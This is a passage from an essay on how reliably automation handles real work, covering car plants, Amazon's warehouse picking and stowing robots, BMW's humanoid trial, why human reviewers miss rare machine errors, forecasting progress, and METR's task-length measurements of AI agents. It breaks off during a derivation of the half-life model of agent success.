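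In April 2018, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had relied too heavily on robots. He wrote that its "excessive automation" was his mistake and that "humans are underrated" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). The factory had used what he called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts", which Tesla removed because it did not work. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, he also said that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once.

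On a call with investors that May, Musk described a machine that Tesla had built to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. The machine had trouble picking up the soft material, which human hands could do easily. Tesla then tested whether the mats reduced noise, found that they made no difference and dropped them.

Tesla was making 2,000 Model 3s a week instead of 5,000, which delayed at least $105 million of sales a week at the car's advertised starting price of $35,000. Tesla had also blamed battery production, so robots were not responsible for the whole delay. It reached 5,000 a week at the end of June, after adding an assembly line in a large tent where people did much more of the work.

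### Robots beside people

In 2026 GM installed about 50 robot arms at Factory Zero, its electric vehicle plant in Detroit, to help attach body panels. Factory Zero is the former Hamtramck plant (McGiff, 2026, *Outrage as GM sidelines 1,000 workers at Detroit flagship plant*). The arms are collaborative robots, or cobots, which are usually smaller than the old arms and stop if they bump into something, so they can work beside people without a fence.

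An Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* dates the layoffs to March, before news of the robots' installation in June, and McGiff mentions weak demand for GM's electric vehicles. IBTimes UK's *Meet The 50 Robots That Replaced More Than 1,000 Factory Workers* presents the robots as the cause of the job losses, but each robot would have had to replace more than 20 workers. The union's narrower complaint, that GM could have called back some of the workers instead of installing the robots, is more plausible.

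Carmakers are also testing humanoid robots, usually fewer than ten at a time, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga*. Hyundai plans to put its Atlas humanoids to work at a plant in Georgia by 2028.

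## Robots that pick varied objects

Fixtures in a car plant hold every door panel in the same place, but no fixture can do that for a warehouse bin that holds a book, a bottle of shampoo and a soft toy in a plastic bag. Amazon at first had people pick from such bins. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low wheeled robots drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. Amazon now has more than a million robots. An Amazon vice president cited by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 says only a few thousand of them are arms that can grasp goods or parcels (*百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, 2026).

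### How a pick can fail

To pick an item, a robot has to recognise it among the items around it, choose where to grip it, reach that spot without hitting the shelf and take the item out. Sensors detect some failures much more easily than others.

| Failure | What can detect it | What may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | Vacuum sensor, camera | Very thin items in a pinching gripper |
| Two items at once | Camera, or a scale if the item's weight is on record | A light item stuck behind a heavy one |
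| Wrong item | Camera, barcode reader, or a scale if the weights differ | Two flavours in nearly identical packets |
| Dropped item | Vacuum sensor, camera | An item that falls after the gripper lets go |
| Damaged item | Camera, if the damage shows | Bent pages, or a broken part inside a box |

Some failures also have worse consequences than others. According to *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), a robot that misses an undamaged item can simply try again. If it drops the item on the floor, a person may have to fetch it before it gets in another robot's way. Picking two items at once causes errors later in the process, and someone has to replace a damaged item. If nobody notices a wrong item, the customer receives it.

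### The Amazon Picking Challenge

From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest for research teams. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 round. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a shelf without human help. The teams knew the full set of 25 products in advance. A correct pick earned 10 to 20 points, depending on how crowded the bin was, plus a small bonus for difficult items. Teams lost 3 points for dropping an item, 5 for damaging one, and 12 for removing a wrong one.

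The winner, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. All 26 teams together made only 36 correct picks, with seven wrong items and four drops, and about half the teams scored nothing. Seven of the 36 correct picks were of the same bottle of glue, which stood upright and usually had a bin to itself.

Even a set of 25 familiar products varied in unexpected ways. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made it look quite different on camera, and the crayon boxes had two designs. The organisers let the teams choose which version to face, which they wouldn't be able to do in a real warehouse.

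*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) and *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describe the next two winners. The speeds in the table are the number of items divided by the time.

| Contest | Winner's result | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, picking | 10 of 12 picked | 30 |
| 2016, picking | 9 of 12 picked | 37 |
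| 2016, stowing (putting items on the shelf) | 11 of 12 stowed | 92 |
| 2017, stowing and picking combined | 14 of 16 stowed, 9 picked | 51 |

Correll and colleagues estimated that a person could handle about 400 items an hour, while the best robot of 2015 handled about 30, with a 16% failure rate. The Delft team reported a speed of about 100 an hour for its robot in 2016. That matches its stowing run, when it handled 12 items in just over seven minutes, but its picking was little faster than the previous year's. Stowing was easier because the robot could start with whatever lay on top of the pile and push it blindly into a bin, whereas picking required a specific item that was often behind others on the shelf.

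The contest got harder each year, so these results can't show how quickly the technology improved. The bins were more crowded in 2016. In 2017 half the items were new to the teams, who saw them only 45 minutes before each run. The winning Australian team photographed each new item in seven positions, which took about seven minutes, and spent most of the remaining time training its recognition software on the pictures. Its robot could pick the 40 familiar items with 90% reliability when no other objects were in the way. In the final, the robot picked nine of the ten items on the order. Morrison and colleagues count this as picking all of them, perhaps because the tenth had never reached the shelf.

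### Suction and learned grasping

A mechanical hand needs room on at least two sides of an object, while a suction cup needs only one exposed patch. A suction cup can also hold a floppy bag without a model of its shape. In 2015, eight of the nine teams that used suction scored points, compared with five of the 16 that told the organisers they relied on grippers alone. Better teams may have been more likely to choose suction, but the 2016 and 2017 winners both made it their main tool. They kept a pinching gripper for things like a mesh pencil cup, which lets air through.

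Suction also makes some failures easy to detect. Delft's robot checked the vacuum after each attempt. If there was no seal, it treated the item as having fallen back into the bin and tried again later.

Choosing where to put the suction cup was still difficult. For rigid items, Delft's software matched the camera's depth measurements to a stored 3D model, then applied rules engineers had written for different shapes. Reflective packaging spoiled the measurements, and a warehouse with millions of products could hardly maintain a model of each. The 2017 winner instead looked for places the cup could grip on any surface the camera could see.

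Later systems learned from the results of their own picks. Amazon's Robin arm lifts sealed parcels from a jumbled pile, which is easier than picking loose goods because parcels vary less in shape and surface. Engineers had tried rules such as taking the largest or highest parcel first, but the largest may have a smaller one on top, and the highest may have only a corner sticking out of the pile. In *Demonstrating large-scale package manipulation via learned metrics of pick success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) trained a model on more than 394,000 picks from working warehouses to predict which grasp was most likely to succeed.

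Amazon compared the model with its best rules on about 1.16 million picks each. The model raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, which cut the failure rate by about 19%. This is the best evidence of what learning added, because both methods did the same job on the same kind of robot. The gain was worthwhile, but halving the failure rate would take more than three improvements of that size.

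### Vulcan and the items it leaves to people

Loose goods are harder for robots to handle. Amazon's Vulcan robot, introduced in 2025, stows items in pods and picks items from them. Pods are tall fabric shelving units with elastic bands across each bin to stop things falling out. Vulcan works on the highest and lowest rows, so that employees don't have to climb ladders or crouch, and people do the rest.

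Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the millions of products the company sells. This is a share of product types, so the share of orders the robot can fill may be different. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the picking system, and 虎嗅网 reports the outcomes of 6,561 requests sent to it from January to March 2025.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
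| Robot took out the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot never tried to take out the item | 1,404 | 21.4% |

The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts but, as BTW Media points out, completed only 71.5% of the requests. About 19.4% went to people because the robot could not deal with the bands or the software could not plan a safe pick. Sometimes it could not identify the item with enough certainty or find a good place for the suction cup, or another item was in the way.

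Amazon had also screened out unsuitable requests before they reached the robot. If all products sold equally well and the screening removed only the quarter of products that Vulcan cannot handle, the robot would complete about 54% of all requests for items in the bins it serves (0.75 × 0.715). The true share could be higher or lower, because some products sell far more than others and an easy product can sit in a badly cluttered bin.

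Handing work to a person is harder here than in mail sorting, where a keyer in another state could read an address from its image. When Vulcan cannot plan a pick, the software reassigns the request and a wheeled robot carries the whole pod to a person's workstation. Amazon's researchers warn that the extra trips could add to congestion, and they want better screening so that the robot receives fewer requests it cannot fulfill.

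### What 100,000 stowing attempts showed

Amazon has published more detail about the opposite task, putting items into pods. *Stow* (2025), a paper by its own researchers, analyses 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. Human observers checked every outcome.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% |
| Attempt failed, but the item stayed in the gripper | 9.31% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
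| An item was damaged | 0.24% |
| Other defects, such as an item sticking out of its bin | 0.82% |

Most failures were harmless, because the robot sensed that the item didn't fit and returned it to the queue. The drops often had the same causes, but the robot didn't detect the problem. A soft toy, for example, bent as it caught on the edge of the bin, slid along the outside and fell. Thin and soft items push back too little for the force sensors to detect reliably whether they have gone in.

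Favoring speed also caused some drops. On 4.8% of attempts, the robot failed to clear the elastic bands properly but continued anyway, because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only a few more seconds. However, the bands could fling an item back out, which caused 19% of the drops. The researchers plan to use a model to decide when to abort, instead of always continuing.

The damage had many causes. Falls caused more than a quarter of it, book pages folding back during insertion caused 14%, and the gripper crushing light boxes caused 10%. A gentler grip should protect the boxes, but the books may need their own margins or movements. The researchers consider damage so expensive that the system can be commercially viable only if damage stays very rare.

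In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. They were not yet as reliable as people at working unattended. At about 260 attempts an hour, each robot dropped an item, damaged one or caused another defect roughly every five minutes.

### Growth and cancellation

Amazon expects its number of robot arms to more than double in 2026, but Vulcan has spread more slowly than planned. Fortune (May 2025) reported that more Vulcan robots would be installed in the United States and Germany in 2026. By October 2026, Amazon did not expect to expand Vulcan's use until 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026).

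Sparrow, an arm that Amazon introduced in 2022, moves loose goods between partly empty containers so that full ones can go back into storage. Infobae reports that it can recognise hundreds of millions of products, but this does not show how often it picks them successfully. Mistakes also matter less than in Vulcan's task, because no customer is waiting for a particular item. Amazon has begun to equip Sparrow with foundation models, large neural networks that learn from varied data and can serve many tasks. These reduce the need for separate rules for each product, but Amazon's announcement did not include success rates from before and after the change.

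Blue Jay was in use for a much shorter time. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*, presented it in October as a system that coordinates several arms at one station. Amazon said it could already handle about 75% of the types of items the company stored. A February 2026 update to the announcement says Amazon no longer uses it. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes this to high cost, difficulty manufacturing the robot and problems fitting it into warehouse work. According to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, Amazon describes Blue Jay as a prototype and moved the people working on it to other robot projects. Blue Jay's coverage of item types was about the same as Vulcan's, so coverage is a poor guide to whether a robot is worth keeping.

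Nearly all of these numbers come from Amazon. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a broader survey, mentions Magazino's Toru, a mobile robot that can replace human pickers for a restricted range of goods such as shoeboxes. For less standard products, the survey describes robots that carry the goods while people walk alongside and pick. This matches Amazon's experience that carrying is much easier to automate than picking, but the survey gives no failure rates to compare with Vulcan's.

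### One person for many robots

A business can live with a failing robot if a person can put the failure right quickly. If every robot needs its own attendant, cutting interventions from ten an hour to five saves no wages. Once one person looks after several robots, every reduction lets that person take on more of them:

robots per person = minutes the person can work per hour / (interventions per robot per hour × minutes per intervention).

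The table shows the highest share of attempts that can need help, assuming a robot makes 260 attempts an hour, like Amazon's stowing robot, and a person can spend 45 minutes of each hour on interventions. The other 15 minutes allow for breaks and for calls that arrive at the same time.

| Robots per person | If each intervention takes 1 minute | If each takes 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 69% |
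| 5 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 3.5% |

The stowing robot's defect rate was 4.83%, or about 12.6 defects an hour. If each defect took a minute to fix, one person could look after three robots. For one person to look after 20, the defect rate would have to be less than a fifth as high, or the fixes much quicker.

A remote operator can fix some problems quickly. If the software cannot tell which of two packets is the right one, a person looking at the camera image could point to it in a few seconds and then help a robot in another building. Some of the requests that Vulcan now passes to people might be handled this way. But 78% of the stowing robot's defects were items that had fallen, which a remote operator can't pick up.

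A remote operator also can help only with errors that the robots report. Twenty robots with the stowing robot's damage rate would damage about 13 items an hour, and the operator would not learn about any damage the sensors missed. Many robots can also need help at once. If a supplier changes the packaging of a popular product, all 20 robots may get stuck on the same day, and most will stand idle while they wait.

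### Humanoid robots at BMW

Humanoid robots are supposed to fit into workplaces built for people, so that factories do not have to rebuild jobs around them. The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After a several-week test in 2024 that BMW Group called successful, two Figure 02 robots from Figure AI worked there for 11 months. They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them in a fixture, where an ordinary industrial robot welded them.

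Assembly Magazine reports that Figure's F.02 robot ran for 1,250 hours at BMW, handled more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure lists three targets: an 84-second cycle, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift.

The totals average out to 72 parts an hour, or one cycle of three parts every 150 seconds. A robot that started a new cycle every 84 seconds would have loaded nearly 80% more. The robot may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the next car, so it didn't necessarily miss the target. Its running time is only about half what a single robot would log by working ten hours every weekday for 11 months.

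The accuracy and intervention targets are hard to meet together. At 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a robot with 99% accuracy would still fail about four times. To finish the shift without human help, it would have to correct those failures itself. Hours run and parts loaded do not show how often the robot did so or how often a person had to step in.

Even a perfect result would be little evidence of how well the BMW robots could pick from mixed bins, because they handled the same few rigid parts all day, much as a fixed robot does. They did, however, have to take the parts from a rack and fit them into place to within millimetres.

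### A stall or steady progress?

Picking success rates have not risen since 2015, but the tasks have become much harder. The best robot picked 83% of its items in 2015 and 75% in 2016, and Vulcan completed 71.5% of its requests in 2025. Over that time the task went from 12 picks out of a set of 25 known products to real orders from packed fabric bins. Stowing gives a somewhat fairer comparison. The 2016 winner put away 92 items an hour in a contest, and Amazon's robot put away 224 an hour in a working warehouse, close to the speed of the people beside it.

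That makes slow progress more likely than a stall, and there is little sign yet of a sudden jump. Learned grasping cut Robin's failures by a fifth, and the doubling of Amazon's robot arms in 2026 starts from a few thousand in a company with more than 1.5 million employees. That doubling could still be the start of rapid growth, because robots become worth buying in large numbers only once their failures are cheap enough to handle.

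Nobody has run the same picking test every year since 2015, and Amazon has not disclosed what share of its picks the arms complete. The Postal Service's count of images sent to keyers shows how useful such a figure would be. Without either measure, a forecaster can tell that the robots have improved but can't estimate how long their errors take to halve.

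## What separates the steady histories from the stalled ones

Only the Postal Service tracked for decades how much work was left to people. The evidence for the other seven cases is rougher, and several entries in this table come from a single test or a company's own figures. The timelines for conversation and picking start with early research tests because nobody recorded a first use.

| Case | Inputs | Error curve | Time to routine use | Who catches errors | Cost of a silent error | Work left to people |
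|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect calls | Five words, often inside a sentence | No series; 95% of suitable calls automated in trials | About a year | The caller or the person called | A lost or unwanted call | About 5% of suitable calls |
| Conversation | Any speech | Halved about every four years, with a stall from 2004 to 2011 | 27 years, for clear calls | The speaker or a reader | From nothing to a wrong dose | Checking records and medical notes |
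| Weather bulletins (METEO) | Five sentence types | Flat soon after launch | Almost none | The program; later a reviser | A wrong forecast | A fifth of sentences; later, revising all output |
| Any text | Anything written | Stalled from the 1960s to at least 1981; jumped in 2016 | Up to 50 years | The reader, or a paid editor | From nothing to a wrong dose | Editing paid translations |
| Postal addresses | Any handwriting, but only real addresses | Keying halved every six years, unevenly | Three years, for half of handwriting | The address list, then the letter carrier | A late letter | 2.3 million images a day |
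| Cheques and documents | Cheque amounts; any page | Series too short to tell | Months, for cheques | Clerks; arithmetic on invoices | A wrong payment | 17% of cheques in one test |
| Car plants | Parts in fixtures; loose parts in final assembly | Welding and painting nearly complete; final assembly stalled | About 25 years | Sensors, then line workers | A faulty car | Most of final assembly |
| Warehouse picking | Millions of products in crowded bins | Probably slow progress; no fixed test | Not yet routine after 11 years | Sensors, floor staff, the customer | A wrong or damaged item | 28.5% of one robot's requests, and most other picking |

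Early usefulness and steady improvement did not always go together. METEO and NYNEX's telephone-number service saved a lot of labour almost from the first day and then hardly changed. Speech recognition and open translation improved enormously over the decades, but people still check much of their output. Postal reading is the clearest case of a technology that was useful early and kept improving.

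### Limited inputs

The best evidence that limiting the inputs helps automation succeed comes from car plants. The same companies, with the same money and similar robots, automated nearly all of the welding and painting but very little of the final assembly, because fixtures could hold steel panels still but not a wiring harness.

Narrow inputs did not guarantee reliability. METEO's inputs were about as limited as written language gets, yet its coverage stopped rising and the Translation Bureau later had people revise its output. Free translation services accept any text and reached hundreds of millions of users without anyone revising their output. The robots in the 2015 picking contest handled only 25 known items, but the best one still failed on a sixth of its picks because the items could lie in any position.

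Handwriting also varies without limit, but a machine reading the mail only has to match it to one of a finite number of real addresses. Callers to AT&T could say "collect" in any sentence they liked, and the machine still had only a few possible answers to choose from. Limiting the possible answers can therefore provide much of the reliability that comes from limiting the inputs.

Limiting the cases a system must handle, as a grammar or a fixture does, does more to explain an early start than steady improvement. Once the grammar or fixture covers the normal cases, most of the remaining failures are in cases its designers decided would take too much work to cover.

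### Flagged failures and the price of help

NYNEX showed how much a machine gains from detecting its own failures. Its filter removed nearly all of the wrong telephone numbers without changing the recogniser, but it declined most of the calls. Free machine translation, however, spread further than any other technology in the table while flagging almost none of its errors. Amazon's stowing robot catches about two thirds of its failures before they do harm, and the other third still keeps an attendant busy.

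A flag is more useful when a person can resolve it quickly and at low cost. A postal keyer needed about four seconds per image, so the Postal Service could start with machines that failed on 65% of the mail. TAUM-Aviation, the Canadian project for translating aircraft manuals, translated over half of its input acceptably but still cost more than human translation because revision was so slow and expensive.

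The human share of the work may not fall, though, even when it is easy for people to help the machine. Canada usually needs only one translator on duty for its weather alerts, but that person now reads every draft, whereas METEO's early translators saw only the sentences it had left untranslated. Easy help may even slow automation. If a car worker can straighten a crooked panel by hand, the company has less reason to build a robot that can.

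### The cost of an error

The same software can translate a hotel review unchecked but require a qualified reviewer in an American hospital. Only the consequences of an error differ between the two uses, so this is the strongest case for those consequences as an explanation.

Weather warnings show that the harm from an error matters relative to what people would have without the machine. A mistranslated tornado warning is equally dangerous on either side of the border, but only the US National Weather Service publishes some machine translations unchecked, because the alternative there is often no translation at all. Nor do errors fall faster when they are minor. A wrong bottle of shampoo is a minor mistake, but picking is the least automated job in the table.

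### New methods

Deep neural networks ended the stall on Switchboard, the standard test of speech recognition in telephone conversations. Progress returned to its pace of the late 1990s but was no faster.

A change of method helped less in warehouses. Learned grasping cut the failures of Amazon's parcel-lifting arm by about 19%, a welcome improvement but far too small to end a stall.

A new method can also remove an older safeguard. Canada's current AI tool, unlike METEO, does not reject the sentences it is likely to mistranslate. A tool can therefore make fewer errors and still need more checking, so a jump in accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much labour it will save.

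None of the five explanations separates the steady histories from the stalled ones in all eight cases. The most useful pattern combines two of them with one condition: machines entered routine use early when they could easily pass their failures to a person, or when whoever suffered from an error could tolerate it. Later changes in the error rate depended much more on new methods and on whether anyone kept paying for improvements.

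### Average performance and the worst case

A benchmark score does not show whether the remaining mistakes are acceptable for a particular job. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Alyssa Vance, 2022) used this to explain why image and language software was advancing so quickly while self-driving cars were still not in wide use thirteen years after Google began its project. Benchmarks reward good average performance, but driving requires a machine to match people's performance in the worst case.

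On MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digits, the top programs get about 99.9% right. The test has only 10,000 images, and a handful are ambiguous, so it could hardly measure anything better. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. Vance calls these rough estimates and says each further "nine" of reliability typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

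Going from one error in 1,000 to one in 10 billion takes about 23 halvings, which would take 98 years at Switchboard's pace. No history in the table comes close to one error in 10 billion, which raises the question of whether people reach that rate by getting individual decisions right.

Several commenters under Vance's post thought not. ArthurB pointed out that a driver can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. If drivers made one slip every ten miles (an invented rate), only one slip in 10 million would end in a death, and other drivers, seat belts and wide lanes would help prevent the rest, along with the driver's own corrections. RedMan credited road and vehicle engineers with some of the nines, and dsj credited institutions, whose safeguards don't depend on one person. Bucky suggested a selection effect, in which tasks that people were bad at would not exist or would be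 less strict.

JBlack answered this argument well. If surgeons are reliable only because of their training and procedures, and an AI system cannot use those, then the surgeons are still more reliable and the hospital should keep them.

Ivan Vendrov made a different objection, that a digit reader could perhaps get to six or seven nines by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images. Chow's work on character readers involved a similar idea. Ash Gray doubted that this would carry over to more complicated tasks without a lot of engineering for each one. Even for digits, the result would be hard to verify, since someone would have to check about 3 million answers without finding a mistake.

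The objections seriously weaken the figure of one in 10 billion, but they weaken the distinction behind it much less. A hospital told that a translation program is 92% accurate still doesn't know how often the program gets a dose wrong. Vance had also worked on an automated drive-through for McDonald's, where the language model was not allowed to generate any text and people approved every line in advance. This is another example of limiting the answers when nobody can limit what customers say.

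### Why people miss rare errors

Many of the arrangements in the table rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this safeguard is weaker than it looks. In the industrial process plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automated what they could because they considered operators unreliable, then left the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

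She wrote that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display that hardly ever changes. Operators also stop watching closely once a machine has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When the machine does fail, the operator has to deal with an abnormal situation using skills that have gone rusty. Nearly three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found the same problems.

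Psychologists have since studied part of this in the laboratory by asking people to search for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated the effect on how well people tell a target from its surroundings from the effect on how much evidence they demand before reporting one. The effect on evidence demanded was very large, and the effect on telling targets apart was not statistically significant. That makes some sense, since someone who hardly ever sees a target will nearly always be right to say there isn't one.

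Attention matters too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls and asked them, after one search in four, whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare in the majority of their analyses. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a more reliable machine and found no such link, but it had only 16 participants.

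For human review, the result is that part of every improvement in the machine disappears. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% purely because targets became rarer. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items and behaves in the same way:

| Machine's errors | Share the reviewer misses | Errors left after review | Items read per error caught |
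|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 167 |

Although the machine has become ten times better, the checked result is only two and a half times better. The reviewer now has to read 15 times as much to catch each error. Dropping the review would raise the number of errors from 4 back to 10, but an owner who looks at the last column will want to drop it.

The real effect may be smaller than this. Participants in laboratory studies often learn after every trial whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback was associated with a larger effect. The smallest studies also had the most extreme results. On the other hand, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time in most of the experiments, and few tested anything as rare as the errors of a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 items.

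Better machines still usually give better results. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people with highly reliable aids are faster and more accurate than people with poor ones, and an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than none. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an exception. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate.

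Most remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including filming the searchers and showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at. The researchers instead planted known targets among the real searches, as airport security systems already do with images of fictitious weapons. People then found more of the real targets, but mainly the kinds that resembled the planted ones. If a company planted wrong digits in invoices, its clerks might catch more wrong digits but still overlook an invented sentence.

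Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Mail sorting comes close. A keyer sees only the images that the machine has rejected, so every image needs work and the keyer doesn't have to watch for rare errors. A letter carrier may catch a misdirected letter because carriers already read the addresses on their rounds. The Canadian translator has a harder job, because he or she has to stay alert for rare errors while reading one good draft about snowfall after another.

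### Eight cases are not a sample

Five explanations that can each be true or false of a case allow 32 combinations, and eight cases are too few to distinguish them. The cases are also not independent. John Pierce helped stop American research on both speech recognition and translation, and neural networks later changed both fields within a few years of each other. These two stalls and two recoveries are therefore weaker evidence than four separate observations would be.

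Survivorship bias makes the history of these systems look better than it was. Companies publish figures about the systems they are proud of, and a machine that lasts thirty years leaves more documents than one dropped after a few months. Amazon's Blue Jay is in the record only because Amazon had announced it shortly before dropping it.

The measures are also hard to compare. Researchers changed the page-reading tests and made the picking contest harder, so some of the curves have no fixed starting point. Other figures come from benchmarks and overstate how well the systems work in real use. Commercial services still made more errors on Switchboard in 2022 than Microsoft's research system had in 2017. Comparing the research figure with the Postal Service's count of real envelopes would make speech recognition look closer to finished than it was.

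### Whether past rates predict later ones

Economists have tested a related question on much more data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for products such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They pretended to stand at each point in the past, extended the recent trend and compared the forecast with what happened. In their model,

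log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock.

The shocks stay in the series and pile up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version that allowed for this fitted well. Trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

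In the same study, costs that fell faster were also more erratic. Applying this relationship to error rates is a stretch, since the study covered only costs, but it gives an idea of the uncertainty. For an error rate of 5% that has halved every 4.2 years for 16 years, the central forecast for ten years later is just under 1%. The 95% range runs from about 0.2% to 4.5%, so it includes the possibility of barely any progress.

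Error rates on Switchboard show that such a wide range is reasonable. In 2004, a forecast based on the pace of the late 1990s would have put the error rate at about 5% in 2011, but it was still near 15%. A forecast in 2011 that the rate would stay there would have been three times too high by 2017, when the rate was about 5%.

Measuring progress by experience instead of time would probably not have helped much. Under Wright's law, which measures experience by cumulative production, costs fall by a fixed proportion each time that total doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a forecast based on time is wrong, one based on production is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

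These results also depend on a favourable selection. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Some of those were commodities like maize and crude oil, but they also included nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Farmer and Lafond could tell which 13 to drop because they had the whole series. A forecaster with only a few years of data on a new technology has to allow for the chance that it will show no such improvement.

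Falling costs are also easier to benefit from than falling error rates. When solar panels become 10% cheaper, more people find them worth buying. But a translation program that makes 10% fewer mistakes may not save the reviser any work, because someone still has to read every line.

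## Which history best fits software agents

Software agents have a much shorter record than any of the eight older cases, but they have improved faster. METR, a nonprofit research institute that tests AI models, published the best-known measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. Both horizons measure how hard tasks are rather than how long agents take, and agents usually work several times faster than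 people.

The table shows METR's estimates for models released between February and April 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June 2026 it estimated a horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider that figure robust. The people it timed were new to each project, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

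The tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

The original paper also found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, though much of the data was less robust. Horizons followed similar trends across these fields but differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically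 valuable tasks.

### The half-life model

An agent that can do an eight-hour task often can't do a 16-hour one, even when the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. If it has a 50% chance of completing the eight-hour task, it has only a 25% chance of completing the 16-hour one.

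With a failure rate of λ per minute, known as the hazard, the compounding rule gives the success rate on a task of t minutes:

P(success) = e^(−λt).

To find the longest task with success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t, which gives t = ln(1/p) / λ. The failure rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = ln 2 / ln 1.25 = 0.693 / 0.223 = 3.1.

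If three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, all three succeed 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, so the ratio has to be about three.

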